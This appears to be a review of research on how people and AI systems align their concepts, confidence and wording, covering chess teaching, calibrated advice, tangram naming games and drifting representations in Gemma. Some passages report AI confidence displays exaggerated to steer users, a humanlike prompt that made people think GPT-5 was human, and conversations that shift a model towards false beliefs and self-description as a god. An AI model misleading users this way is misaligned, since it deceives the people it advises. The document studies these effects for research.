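A teacher with the same concepts as its student could still teach facts, but not new concepts. The perfectly aligned teacher in the grid lessons, for example, was useful because it had labels the student lacked. The differences between AlphaZero's concepts and people's matter only if the aim is to change how people see the game.

A difference between a network's concepts and people's can also be a defect in the network. The network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but struggles at Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting places. A concept from such a network might work only in familiar positions, so a student needs evidence that a new idea is worth learning. AlphaZero's results provide that evidence. The programs' scores provided it in Brinkmann and colleagues'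 game, where 90% of the first people to choose a player to copy chose a program.

The grandmasters' results fit the idea that a teacher must also connect new concepts to what the student already knows, but they don't test it. The study had no weaker players, for whom the same positions might have been meaningless, and it didn't measure how much each concept differed from those a player already had. Brinkmann and colleagues' pilot experiments come closer to testing it. People discovered simple strategies without help and couldn't learn or pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves, so the programs could add something only with strategies of intermediate difficulty.

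It is also unclear how foreign AlphaZero's concepts are. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but combining them in that position was surprising. Schut and colleagues suspect that people and AlphaZero differ partly in when they consider an idea relevant, since the program puts less weight on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. The grandmasters may therefore have learned to apply familiar concepts in more situations. Checking whether their moves match AlphaZero's can't show whether they did this or learned new concepts. If players sorted positions by similarity before and after the lesson, RSA could show whether the way they organise positions had become more like AlphaZero's.

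Such a comparison would also show where a particular player needs help, which a fixed set of examples cannot take into account. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model teach a person a superhuman chess concept in conversation, using examples and quizzes to find gaps in their understanding. Researchers would then test the person on new positions. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, so that a grandmaster who preferred the natural bishop move could find out what goes wrong with it.

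## AI advice whose confidence is fitted to the user

A doctor who gets a second opinion from an AI system has to decide how far to trust it. Many systems help by attaching a confidence to each prediction, such as a 70% chance of infection, and several recent studies have tried to fit these figures to the user. This aligns only a narrow part of how people see a problem, since two doctors can both be 70% sure of an infection for entirely different reasons. But confidence is easier to work with because people can report it as a number, researchers can check it against outcomes, and changing the confidence an AI displays is far easier than changing its concepts.

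### How accurate confidence can mislead

An AI is well calibrated if about 70% of the cases to which it gives a 70% chance turn out true. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, showed that this may not be enough when the user has information the AI lacks. They proposed a further condition, human-alignment: the chance that an outcome is true should rise, or at least never fall, as the user and the AI become more confident of it. In symbols, if h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′, then

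P(true | user h, AI b) ≤ P(true | user h′, AI b′)

where h and h′ are levels of the user's confidence before seeing the advice, and b and b′ are levels of the AI's. The two don't have to be equal. A user who is always 20 points more cautious than the AI can still be perfectly aligned with it.

Invented figures for 200 patients show how a well-calibrated AI can break this condition:

| | AI's estimate: 20% | AI's estimate: 40% |
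|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubts an infection | 4 of 80 infected (5%) | 4 of 20 infected (20%) |
| Doctor suspects an infection | 16 of 20 infected (80%) | 36 of 80 infected (45%) |
| All patients | 20 of 100 infected (20%) | 40 of 100 infected (40%) |

The bottom row shows that the AI is perfectly calibrated. The doctor's judgment is also informative, since 52 of the 100 suspected patients are infected, compared with only 8 of the 100 others. Yet among suspected patients, infection is more common when the AI's estimate is lower. This could happen if the doctor and the AI share some evidence. When a patient's records look worrying, both react, so the doctor's suspicion adds little to the AI's estimate. But if the doctor is suspicious even though the records look harmless, the doctor has probably noticed something at the bedside.

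Suppose the doctor should treat whenever infection is more likely than not. The best rule is to treat suspected patients only when the AI's estimate is 20%, which gives the right decision for 152 of the 200 patients. But no sensible doctor would treat a patient at 20% and refuse to treat an equally suspicious case at 40%. A doctor who won't do that can do no better than treat every suspected patient, which is right for 144, the same number as without the AI.

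Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose to fix this with multicalibration, which means calibrating the AI separately within each of many groups of cases. Other researchers devised it to make predictions fair to different groups of people, but here the cases are grouped by the user's level of confidence. In the example, the doctor would first report a suspicion or a doubt, and the AI would display 5% or 20% for doubted patients and 80% or 45% for suspected ones. A doctor who trusts higher figures more would then get all 152 right. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that this kind of multicalibration always produces human-alignment.

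The system needs the user's confidence before it gives its own, and it needs enough past cases at every level of user confidence. If the multicalibration is perfect, the displayed figure already includes any information in the doctor's reported confidence, so the doctor can do no better than follow it unless they know something their reported confidence doesn't reflect.

Having a program, rather than the user, weigh the user's judgment against the AI's doesn't solve the problem. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyses two ways of doing this. In one, a program combines the person's answer with the AI's probabilities, but it receives only the answer, not how sure the person was. In the other, a program decides whether the person or the AI should handle each case. That requires learning where each is better, which the program cannot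 fully do if the person relies on information it doesn't have.

### A card game with adjustable alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for violations of alignment in existing data from 471 people in the United States, who had made predictions before and after seeing an AI's confidence. The four tasks were dating a painting, spotting sarcasm, recognising a city, and judging from census details whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. People became more confident of an outcome when the AI was more confident of it. In the census task, however, the outcome was up to 30 percentage points less likely when both the person and the AI were more confident of it. Assisted people did better than the AI alone only in the city task, which had the fewest violations. The tasks differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that alignment was the reason.

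*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a controlled test in which 703 people played an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones. The player guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile and gave their confidence that it was red. The player then saw the AI's confidence and could revise the guess. A correct final guess earned a point, worth 12 pence, and a wrong one lost a point.

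The researchers made sure the AI was calibrated by pairing each of its figures with two piles, one redder than the figure and one less red by the same amount. For a figure of 54%, the piles might be 60% and 48% red. They then varied alignment through the cards they showed people. One group saw a fair sample of each pile. A second saw an exaggerated sample, in which the redder pile looked even redder. A third saw a reversed sample, in which the redder pile tended to look less red, so players tended to be more confident of red when it was less likely. The fourth group also saw reversed samples, but the researchers had realigned the AI's figures by multicalibration, using games played by 302 of the recruits. The other recruits made up the four groups, with about 100 people in each before exclusions.

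The table gives the largest alignment error, which is the biggest drop in the chance of red when neither the player's confidence nor the AI's had fallen. It also gives the AI's average calibration error, from Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's preprint of the study.

| Cards shown | Largest alignment error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Exaggerated sample | 0.10 | 0.090 |
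| Reversed sample | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Reversed sample, realigned AI | 0.12 | 0.033 |

A guess counted as right if it matched the pile's majority colour, whichever card came up. When their first guess was wrong, players with fair or exaggerated samples ended on the right colour at least 15 percentage points more often than players with reversed samples. When their first guess was right, they did so one or two points less often. Better calibration can't explain the advantage, because the AI's figures were best calibrated for the players with reversed samples, who benefited least from them.

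Realigning the AI had a much smaller effect, raising the share of right final guesses by about 2 percentage points whether the first guess was right or wrong. The evidence was strong only for players whose first guess was right. This 2-point gain is a better estimate of the effect of fitting an AI to its users than the 15-point gap, because both groups saw the same kind of cards and only the AI's figures differed. The 15-point gap came from groups that had the same AI but saw different evidence. About a third of the average alignment error remained after realignment, which left some room for a larger gain, and the researchers expect one from finer adjustments and more data.

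The theory doesn't fully explain the 15 points either. It gives an upper limit on how well a sensible user can do, but that limit was nearly the same in every group. The groups differed in how well people used the advice.

### Learning when to follow the advice

People rarely know at first when to trust an AI. In May 2026, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez worked out how much easier alignment makes it to learn this from experience (*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*). They measured regret, the total value a learner loses compared with someone who used the best rule from the start.

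If a user has four levels of confidence and an AI can report 100 confidence values, there are 400 combinations. Without alignment, each combination might require a different decision, and the user has to learn them separately. If H is the number of human confidence levels, B the number of AI confidence values and T the number of decisions the user makes, then worst-case regret (the total loss relative to the best decision rule) grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T), whatever learning method the user follows.

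With perfect alignment, the best rule is a single cutoff for each level of the user's own confidence. A doctor might treat patients she suspects are ill when the AI's figure is above 30%, and patients she doubts are ill when it is above 80%. With four confidence levels, the user has to learn four cutoffs instead of 400 separate lessons. Regret can grow no faster than √(H × T × log T), where H is the number of confidence levels and T is the number of decisions. This bound stays the same if the AI displays four times as many different figures, whereas without alignment the minimum worst-case loss doubles. When H is small enough compared with T, the bound no longer depends on H either and becomes √(T × log T).

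The researchers tested this by running learning programs on the recorded answers from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Each program received a person's confidence and the AI's, made a decision, and then received the correct answer. Programs that looked for cutoffs had lower regret than one that learned each combination of the two confidence levels separately, in all four card-game groups and three of the four earlier tasks. Cutoffs work as long as, at each level of the person's confidence, the chance that the outcome is true rises with the AI's confidence. This condition roughly held in nearly all the data, even with the reversed samples, but it failed in the census task, where the advantage disappeared.

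No one has tested whether people would learn faster in the same way. The proofs also require the learner to find out the truth whatever they decide. A doctor who starts antibiotics immediately may still get the laboratory result later, but a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the customer would have repaid it. Corvelo Benz and colleagues also assume that the degree of alignment stays fixed, but it may change if working with an AI changes how confident people are.

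### Confidence that rubs off

There is evidence that people's confidence moves towards that of an AI they work with. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people do a version of the census task, with 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI, and another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was 80%, while the participants were right about 64% of the time without its help. Their average confidence moved towards the AI's while they worked with it and remained closer afterwards. They saw only the AI's predictions and confidence percentages, so the study did not test whether an agreeable chatbot might inflate a user's confidence through praise.

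This is a different kind of alignment from the condition in the card game, since only average confidence became more similar. It harmed most participants, because 201 of the 270 were overconfident while working with the AI but less confident than it was, so moving closer to the AI took their confidence further from their accuracy. Immediate feedback on their answers weakened the effect, and with feedback the shift was no longer statistically significant after they stopped working with the AI. The study had no group that worked without an AI throughout, so practice may account for part of the change.

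Li and colleagues suggest giving overconfident users a less confident AI. Another approach is to calibrate the user's own confidence. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people whose self-confidence had been calibrated were more likely to settle disagreements with the AI by following whichever of the two was more confident. This is sensible if both are well calibrated.

### A miscalibrated AI that taught calibration

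In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether an AI's confidence can teach people to judge better on their own. They asked 300 novices to estimate the probability that a white blood cell in a picture was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. Participants first judged 100 cells, seeing the correct answer after each, and then another 100, seeing an AI's prediction after each. Finally, they took a test without correct answers or AI predictions.

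Every group used the same AI, which was about 94% accurate, but each group of 100 people saw its predictions in a different form. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because the researchers had trained it on human probability judgments. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were below 10% or above 90% for more than four-fifths of the cells. The last saw only a category, blast or non-blast. The calibration errors below are the average squared differences between the stated probabilities and how often the cells were actually blasts.

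| Display | AI's calibration error | Participants' error before the AI | Participants' error in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Recalibrated | 0.005 | 0.062 | No clear change |
| Category only | – | 0.067 | No clear change |

Only the cautious display improved people's calibration. At the start, participants were right about 70% of the time but often gave probabilities near 0% or 100%. The researchers described this with the equation

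log-odds of a blast = α × log-odds of the stated probability + β

where α is 1 if people are exactly as certain as they should be, and lower if they are too certain. (β captures a general lean towards or away from "blast", which was small.) With the cautious display, α rose from 0.29 to 0.55. Ignoring β, an answer of 90% meant a real chance of about 65% before and 77% afterwards, so these participants were still overconfident, but much less so.

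The cautious display apparently worked because its level of certainty suited people who were right 70% of the time. The recalibrated probabilities described the AI more accurately, but they showed near-certainty to people who were already too certain. Participants do not seem to have learned which cells were difficult. Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 points with all three displays, and further analyses found no sign that people with the cautious display had become better at distributing their certainty between cells, only that they had become less certain overall. This fits Li and colleagues' finding and suggests that the same display could make an underconfident learner's calibration worse.

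The study covers one task in one session, so it doesn't show whether the improvement lasts or carries over to other judgments. Simply warning people that they are too certain could probably help many of them, and the experiment doesn't show that a cautious AI works better than such a warning.

### Helping now and teaching for later

The confidence display that best helps people learn may be the wrong one for decisions they make with the AI present. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that exaggerating an AI's confidence made people's assisted answers more accurate. They used the same four tasks as the alignment studies, and the average answer of earlier participants stood in for the AI's advice. People changed their answers only about half the time after seeing the advice. The researchers trained a small network to predict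 these reactions and used it to choose the displayed confidence that should lead to the best final answers. A more assertive display can get people to take good advice they would otherwise ignore. The researchers acknowledge that it also misleads people, and they do not recommend it for practical use.

Nobody has yet shown both effects in the same task. Hegeman and colleagues' participants gave their answers before seeing the AI's and couldn't revise them, so the experiment doesn't show which display would have been most useful as advice. But *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how such a conflict can arise. The model concerns which evidence an AI shows a user, and that is closer to how a person understands a problem than the AI's confidence is.

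In one example, an algorithm chooses which of three tests a doctor uses to predict a patient's risk. The tests' true weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor gives them 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Using a test adds the squared difference between its two weights to the expected error, and leaving it out adds the square of its true weight. Using test 1 therefore adds 0.25 and leaving it out adds 0.09, so the doctor currently does better without it, even though it is the most informative test.

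Now suppose that the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. The total error then develops as follows:

| Patients so far | Tests 2 and 3 only | All three tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0925 | 0.2525 |
| 2 | 0.1825 | 0.2525 |
| 3 | 0.2725 | 0.2525 |

By the third patient, the gains from teaching the doctor outweigh the initial loss. Whether the algorithm should teach depends on how much its designers value later patients compared with the present one. In this example, if each decision counts for less than 64% of the one before it, the algorithm should never use test 1, and the doctor will never learn to read it. If later decisions count for more, it should use test 1 from the start. Noti and colleagues proved that some plan that uses the same tests every time is always optimal, so the algorithm gains nothing by delaying teaching. They also found that it is worth showing more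 informative evidence to people who learn faster.

In an emergency, it makes sense to work with what the doctor already understands. On a training ward, some early mistakes are acceptable if someone protects the patients from them. The algorithm in the example is given the doctor's beliefs and learning speed, but real designers have to estimate both. A system could also keep the two purposes separate. Hegeman and colleagues propose always keeping the AI's calibrated probability available and openly labelling any version adjusted for teaching.

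## People and language models naming shapes together

An AI system can fit its confidence to a user by changing a single number. Agreeing on what words refer to is harder, because two partners can use the same phrase for different things without noticing until something goes wrong. Psychologists use tangrams to study how people reach this agreement. Tangrams are silhouettes built from the same seven geometric pieces, and the figures have no agreed names. One player, the director, describes a figure, and another, the matcher, has to pick it out from a set. They then repeat the game with the same figures.

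### How two people settle on a name

Over several rounds, long descriptions shrink to a few words. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, describe a pair who played with photographs of baskets instead of tangrams. By the third round they had settled on "scary rodent" for one basket. (LVLMs are language models that also take images.)

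A short name like this is a convention, though Zeng and other researchers call it a conceptual pact when only one pair uses it and keep "convention" for names that a whole community shares. The name depends on common ground, which is what both partners know and assume the other knows, so "scary rodent" means little to somebody who missed the earlier rounds.

Researchers disagree about how speakers come to share words. Some think speakers keep a model of their partner, including what the partner knows and how they will understand a phrase. Others think priming, in which hearing a word makes people more likely to use it, could be enough. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reviews evidence for partner models. In one experiment, people describing postcards of New York used place names alone when they believed their listener was a New Yorker, and fuller descriptions when they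 didn't. In another, people reused a computer's words more when its start-up screen presented it as basic rather than advanced. Priming alone doesn't explain why these beliefs about the partner matter. But the experiments don't show that every shared word requires a partner model, and both mechanisms may be at work.

In Wu and Cai's account, a speaker balances how well a particular partner will understand the words against the effort of saying them. This explains why speakers shorten their descriptions. Once a partner knows which figure is the "leaping dancer", describing its arms and legs takes effort and adds nothing. A language model has no comparable effort to save, so there is less reason for it to shorten its descriptions.

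### Fifty rounds with ten figures

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of two people, a person and OpenAI's GPT-5, and two copies of GPT-5. Each pair played 50 rounds, in five blocks that each used the same ten humanlike tangrams once, and the players swapped the roles of director and matcher after every round. The matcher couldn't ask questions, but after each pick both players saw which figure the director had meant and which one the matcher had chosen. The 109 people in the final data did not know whether their partner was a person or a program. GPT-5 received the same instructions as the people, plus some on formatting.

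| | Two people | Person and GPT-5 | Two GPT-5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, first block | 81% | 54% | 56% |
| Correct choices, last block | 93% | About 70% | 99% |
| Words per description, first to last block | 20 to 6 | In between, ending near 30 | 58 to 56 |
| Word overlap with the previous block | 0.23, rising to 0.43 | 0.23, rising to 0.30 | Highest throughout, ending at about twice the level for two people |
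| Descriptions by analogy | 68% | 24% | 5% |
| Geometric descriptions | 12% | 23% | 38% |
| Mixed descriptions | 13% | 52% | 57% |

Random guessing would be correct 10% of the time. People mostly used analogies such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 tended to list triangles and angles. In the mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not adopt. When GPT-5 described a figure to a person, it was no more likely to reuse its earlier wording if that wording had worked. In every other combination of director and matcher, success made players more likely to reuse their wording.

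The overlap figures understate how consistent people are. Overlap is the number of distinct words two descriptions share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. If a director shortens "leaping dancer with one arm raised" to "leaping dancer", the overlap is only 2/6, even though every word in the new description comes from the old one. GPT-5's descriptions stayed long, so shortening reduced their overlap only slightly.

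Jones and colleagues then tested whether GPT-5's style was the problem. They prompted it to use analogies, keep descriptions very short and shorten them further during the game. A description might now begin as "leaping dancer" followed by details of the head, arms and legs, and end as just "leaping dancer". A new group of 142 people completed this second experiment with either a human partner, GPT-5 on its original prompt or GPT-5 on the new, humanlike prompt.

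The new prompt had the intended effect on style. Descriptions in the mixed pairs were about as short as those in pairs of people, and 53% of them were analogies. GPT-5 also became more likely to keep wording that had succeeded. The mixed pairs chose correctly more often than with the original prompt, though the evidence for this is fairly weak (p = 0.04). They were still clearly less accurate than pairs of people, and their word overlap was also lower.

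People and GPT-5 did much better than random guessing at understanding each other, but the humanlike style may have made people overestimate how well they were doing. With the new prompt, 59% believed their partner was human, compared with 12% under the original prompt and 84% of those whose partner really was human. People also rated GPT-5 as more helpful and adaptable with the new prompt.

### What the mixed pairs lacked

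Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need a shared way of interpreting what they see. Two copies of GPT-5 have the same architecture, training and prompt, so they can build on each other's descriptions, as two people can. Representational alignment would then be helping them communicate, but the study measured correct choices and wording, not how either partner organised the figures.

The first-block scores don't fit this explanation well. If GPT-5 saw the tangrams as its copy did, it should have understood its copy better than it understood a person from the start. But it scored 56% with its copy, and the mixed pairs scored 54%. (The 54% combines rounds in which the person described and rounds in which GPT-5 did, so it could hide a difference between them.) The two copies differed from the mixed pairs in how fast they improved, reaching 86% by the second block.

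The models may have improved by recognising repeated text. After each round, the matcher knew both the description and the right figure. If the director later repeated nearly the same 56 words, the matcher could find the figure by comparing descriptions, even if it had trouble seeing the dancer or the triangles. A person who shortens or rephrases a description removes this advantage. That would explain the first experiment fairly well, though the humanlike prompt led to shorter descriptions and more reuse of successful wording without closing the gap.

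Another possibility is that GPT-5 sees tangrams poorly. Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, gave six image-and-text models the first message that human directors had sent about one of twelve tangrams. The models picked the right figure 15–39% of the time, compared with about 77–80% for people and 8% for guessing. In a larger set of 1,013 tangrams, two of the six models, both versions of OpenAI's CLIP, tended to do worse on figures that people named inconsistently, although the correlation was weak. All six models are older and simpler than GPT-5, so while the result shows that the task is hard for machines, it doesn't show how well GPT-5 sees tangrams.

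Comparing players' similarity judgments would help separate these explanations. Before the game, each player could say which tangrams look alike, without naming them, and researchers could compare the answers using RSA. If pairs with more similar judgments then did better, including among pairs of people, that would support Jones and colleagues' interpretation. If the mixed pairs still failed despite having similar judgments, the problem would more likely be how the partners use descriptions.

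Zeng and colleagues' basket study offers some indirect evidence that copies of a model benefit from being alike. The researchers mostly used GPT-5.2, but in a few extra games they paired it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. After four rounds, these mixed pairs placed between 8% and 63% of the baskets correctly, compared with 77% for two copies of GPT-5.2 in the main experiment. Two different models can therefore fail together much as a person and a model do. However, the researchers ran each combination no more than twice.

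In the main basket experiment, partners chatted freely and one of them directed throughout. Pairs of people improved from 80% to over 90% accuracy in four rounds. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy began at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points a round. When a person directed GPT-5.2, the pairs had the lowest starting accuracy and never improved, although they wrote the most. Part of the decline under GPT-5.2's direction occurred because it sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which is a different problem from seeing the baskets differently.

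Two GPT-5.2 copies also got worse in that experiment, while Jones and colleagues' GPT-5 copies became nearly perfect. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), written by members of both groups, investigates this discrepancy. They ran 40 sessions with pairs of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 copies and this time kept the pictures from earlier rounds available to the models. Accuracy was high in every condition, which suggests that not having those pictures contributed to the earlier decline.

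In the same experiment, pairs of models told to be informative but concise stayed wordy, at about 1,250 words a round for GPT-5.2 and 710 for GPT-5.5. Pairs told to make descriptions as short as possible and shorten them over rounds used 63% and 76% fewer words, respectively. With this second instruction, GPT-5.5 settled on names such as "tall cylinder" and placed 97.5% of the baskets correctly. The two prompts also differed in format and in the reasoning they asked for, so the shortening instruction may not account for the whole difference. The models could clearly produce short, stable names, but playing repeated rounds did not lead them to do so without an explicit instruction to shorten.

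High word overlap can also be misleading. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared real partners with artificial pairs, made by matching what one player said about a tangram with what a player in another game said about the same tangram at a similar stage. Among people, real partners shared expressions far more often than the artificial pairs did. Among GPT-5 copies, about 98% of messages contained a shared expression in both cases. GPT-5's messages were about eight times as long as people's, so they would nearly always share something, and the measure had little room to show an effect of playing together. Overlap is therefore poor evidence for a convention between models, but Jones and colleagues' rise from 56% to 99% is a good sign that GPT-5 does learn from earlier rounds.

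### Who moves in ordinary conversations

Outside such games, people and chatbots do pick up each other's wording, and the chatbots do so more. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, analysed real conversations with ChatGPT in eight languages. The measure is

P(reply contains a feature | previous message contains it) − P(reply contains it)

If "file" appears in 10% of a speaker's replies, but in 54% of replies to messages that contain it, the score for that word is 0.44. Blevins calculated such scores for common nouns, most of which had synonyms the speaker could have used, and for types of function words, such as pronouns and articles. The English results, with two sets of conversations between people for comparison, were:

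| | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT towards its users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users towards ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People in technical-support chats | 0.020–0.022 | 0.103–0.104 |

Users moved towards ChatGPT about as much as people move towards each other. ChatGPT moved towards users two to three times as much, and the imbalance held in all eight languages. ChatGPT's role as the one answering questions is unlikely to explain this on its own. Answering a question does require using its terms, but in the technical-support chats, helpers and the people they helped scored almost the same.

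Function words reflect style, since people choose them largely without thinking. Nouns are closer to meaning but mostly reflect the topic of conversation. A model that writes "strategy" after its user does may still differ considerably from the user on what makes a strategy good. Priming could also produce the same scores. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025), an earlier study of models' writing style, connects its results to research on priming in language models. The scores therefore don't show that ChatGPT models its user, or that the two organise concepts alike.

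The scores showed no consistent rise or fall as conversations went on. Blevins cites Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) as an exception. They studied 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o and found that users' personal pronouns grew more like the model's. Because Blevins compares neighbouring messages, the flat trend doesn't rule out a gradual drift in a model's internal state or a lasting change in how its users write. Blevins's conversations come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

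Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, report a decline instead. They scored how similar neighbouring messages were in shared words, function words, politeness and emotional tone, using 15,881 conversations with ChatGPT and 10,784 between people. Similarity fell early in both sets, then levelled off between people but kept falling with ChatGPT. The trend is weak, with ChatGPT's replies becoming less similar to the user's messages in 56% of conversations and more similar in 44%. The result doesn't contradict Blevins's, because Blevins's measure subtracts how often a speaker uses a word anyway, while raw similarity can fall when the user moves on to another task. The people in the comparison were also chatting as equals about assigned reading, while ChatGPT's users mostly wanted help and received far longer replies.

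Mood and story content are a little closer to meaning than function words are. In *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (Fundal and Bizzoni, 2026), 87 people each wrote a story with one of four language models, taking turns of about 25–30 words. The models followed the emotional tone of the person's preceding turn more strongly (a slope of 0.232) than people followed the tone of the model's (0.091). People also contributed more new material. Seeing the story so far improved another language model's predictions by about 1.4 bits per token (a word or part of one) for people's turns and 2.1 for the models' more predictable turns. The study didn't test whether a model that follows a story's mood also understands its characters the way its co-author does.

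### Repairing a mismatch about "clearer"

When someone asks a chatbot to make a text "clearer" or "more optimistic", neither side can point to the right answer, which the tangram players could do after each round. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) proposes a way to find and repair mismatches in what the two sides mean by such words. In its main example, a client asks a designer to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old. The designer adds cartoons and bright colours, but the client wanted bold shapes and less text. If the client then says "less childish", the designer may change the colours and leave the clutter.

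A frame describes how one partner understands the task. It lists the relevant attributes (such as colour and amount of text), their preferred values, how they depend on each other, which ones matter most, and what is not allowed. It also includes a broader comparison, such as to a museum display or a birthday invitation. The partners' frames need to match only where a difference would affect the task.

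Partners repair a mismatch through "moves", which fall into three families. Suppose that a manager asks for a "more optimistic" announcement after a bad year, and the model fills it with cheerful adjectives:

| What the move changes | What the manager might say |
|---|---|
| The information about the situation | "The readers have just heard about job cuts." |
| The way the model works out an interpretation | "Imagine one of them reading this on Monday morning." |
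| The frame itself | "Keep all the risks, but give the recovery plan more weight than the tone." |

The model can also show which attributes it took "optimistic" to involve, or offer two versions that differ in only one of them. In one of Subramonyam and colleagues' examples, a program writes quiz questions that miss what is important in a textbook passage. It shows the teacher that its criteria for importance include how often a name appears and where a sentence appears in the passage. The teacher deletes the criterion about names, asks what a student would need to apply the idea to a new problem, and gives causes more weight. The program then writes new questions.

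Nobody has yet tested whether these moves work. Subramonyam and colleagues drew their examples from problems reported with three earlier systems, and they acknowledge that conceptual mismatches may not have caused those problems. They also warn that the frame a model displays may not match its internal processing. A teacher could delete a criterion from the list and the model could still use it, so a test would have to check the new questions as well as the revised frame.

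The basket study gives some reason to think that being able to talk is not enough. Participants could ask and explain as much as they liked, but some people who tried to clarify GPT-5.2's descriptions gave up. A useful experiment would let one group of mixed pairs chat freely and give another group the same chat with the proposed moves built in, then compare how often each group chooses correctly and how much work it takes.

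## How long conversations draw a model towards its user

Blevins found that ChatGPT picks up its users' nouns from one message to the next, but a model can borrow a word without changing how it represents the thing the word refers to. To see whether a conversation changes more than the wording, researchers have to read the model's activations as the conversation goes on. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mostly using the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They measured where the model places an answer on a scale from non-factual to factual. This is narrower than representational alignment, because they didn't compare how the model and a person organise a set of things.

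### Finding a direction for "factual"

The researchers assembled yes/no questions with clear answers, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its activations as it processed the answer. They then trained a linear probe to predict from the activations whether the answer was factual. Supplying both answers also let them see how Gemma represents an answer it would not have given.

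The probe gives every answer a score φ, and the margin score adds up the differences between the right and wrong answers to a set of questions:

margin = Σ [φ(question, factual answer) − φ(question, non-factual answer)]

Suppose the factual answer to a question about chakras scores 2 at the start of a conversation and the false answer scores −1. The question then contributes 3 to the margin. If the scores end up at −2 and 1, it contributes −3, and the answers have flipped. If both scores instead fall by 2, it still contributes 3, so a general drift towards "non-factual" doesn't count as a flip.

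The first version of the probe failed a simple test. The researchers told Gemma that it was "opposite day", when every answer should be the reverse of the truth, and gave it two examples of wrong answers. The margin turned negative, even for basic science. The probe had probably learned to detect which answer is appropriate for the model to give, rather than which answer is factual. Outside opposite day, the two are nearly always the same.

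Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on questions asked with and without the opposite-day prompt, and labelled each answer by whether it was true, regardless of the prompt. A direction that tracks the appropriate answer gets the opposite-day examples wrong, so the training favours one that works in both situations. They used this more robust probe for the rest of the study.

### What flips and what stays

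They then fed Gemma two ready-made conversations as though it had written the model's side itself. One was a published conversation about whether a language model is conscious. The other was a role play in which the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. In both, the margin for questions about the conversation's own topic turned negative, while the margin for general facts stayed roughly where it was. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way:

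| Questions answered correctly | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Machine consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The questions about what kind of system the model is (such as "Are you a large language model?") were meant to be neutral, but it isn't surprising that a model does worse on them after a script in which it calls itself a god. The chakra questions are a better test of factuality than the questions about machine consciousness, because people dispute the right answers to the latter.

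When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, repeating the user's messages from the script with small adjustments, its representations shifted much as they had with the script. Fiction had a far weaker effect. After Gemma processed a story about a civilisation inside the sun, its representations of that topic hardly changed. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious shifted its representations somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did.

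The researchers also added one exchange to the end of the chakra script. The user says that the model has been under evaluation and asks it to report any problems with its replies, and the model criticises them. This brought the margin for chakra questions back up considerably, although it stayed below zero. The margin for general facts got slightly worse, perhaps because a model that is asked to criticise itself becomes less sure of everything. The model still answered 94.8% of the general questions correctly.

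The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed similar but weaker shifts, and the 4-billion version showed hardly any. Qwen3 14B, a model from another family, also flipped on opposite day. Its answers to the consciousness questions were no better than chance to begin with, so it could not be used for that conversation.

### A changed belief or a role

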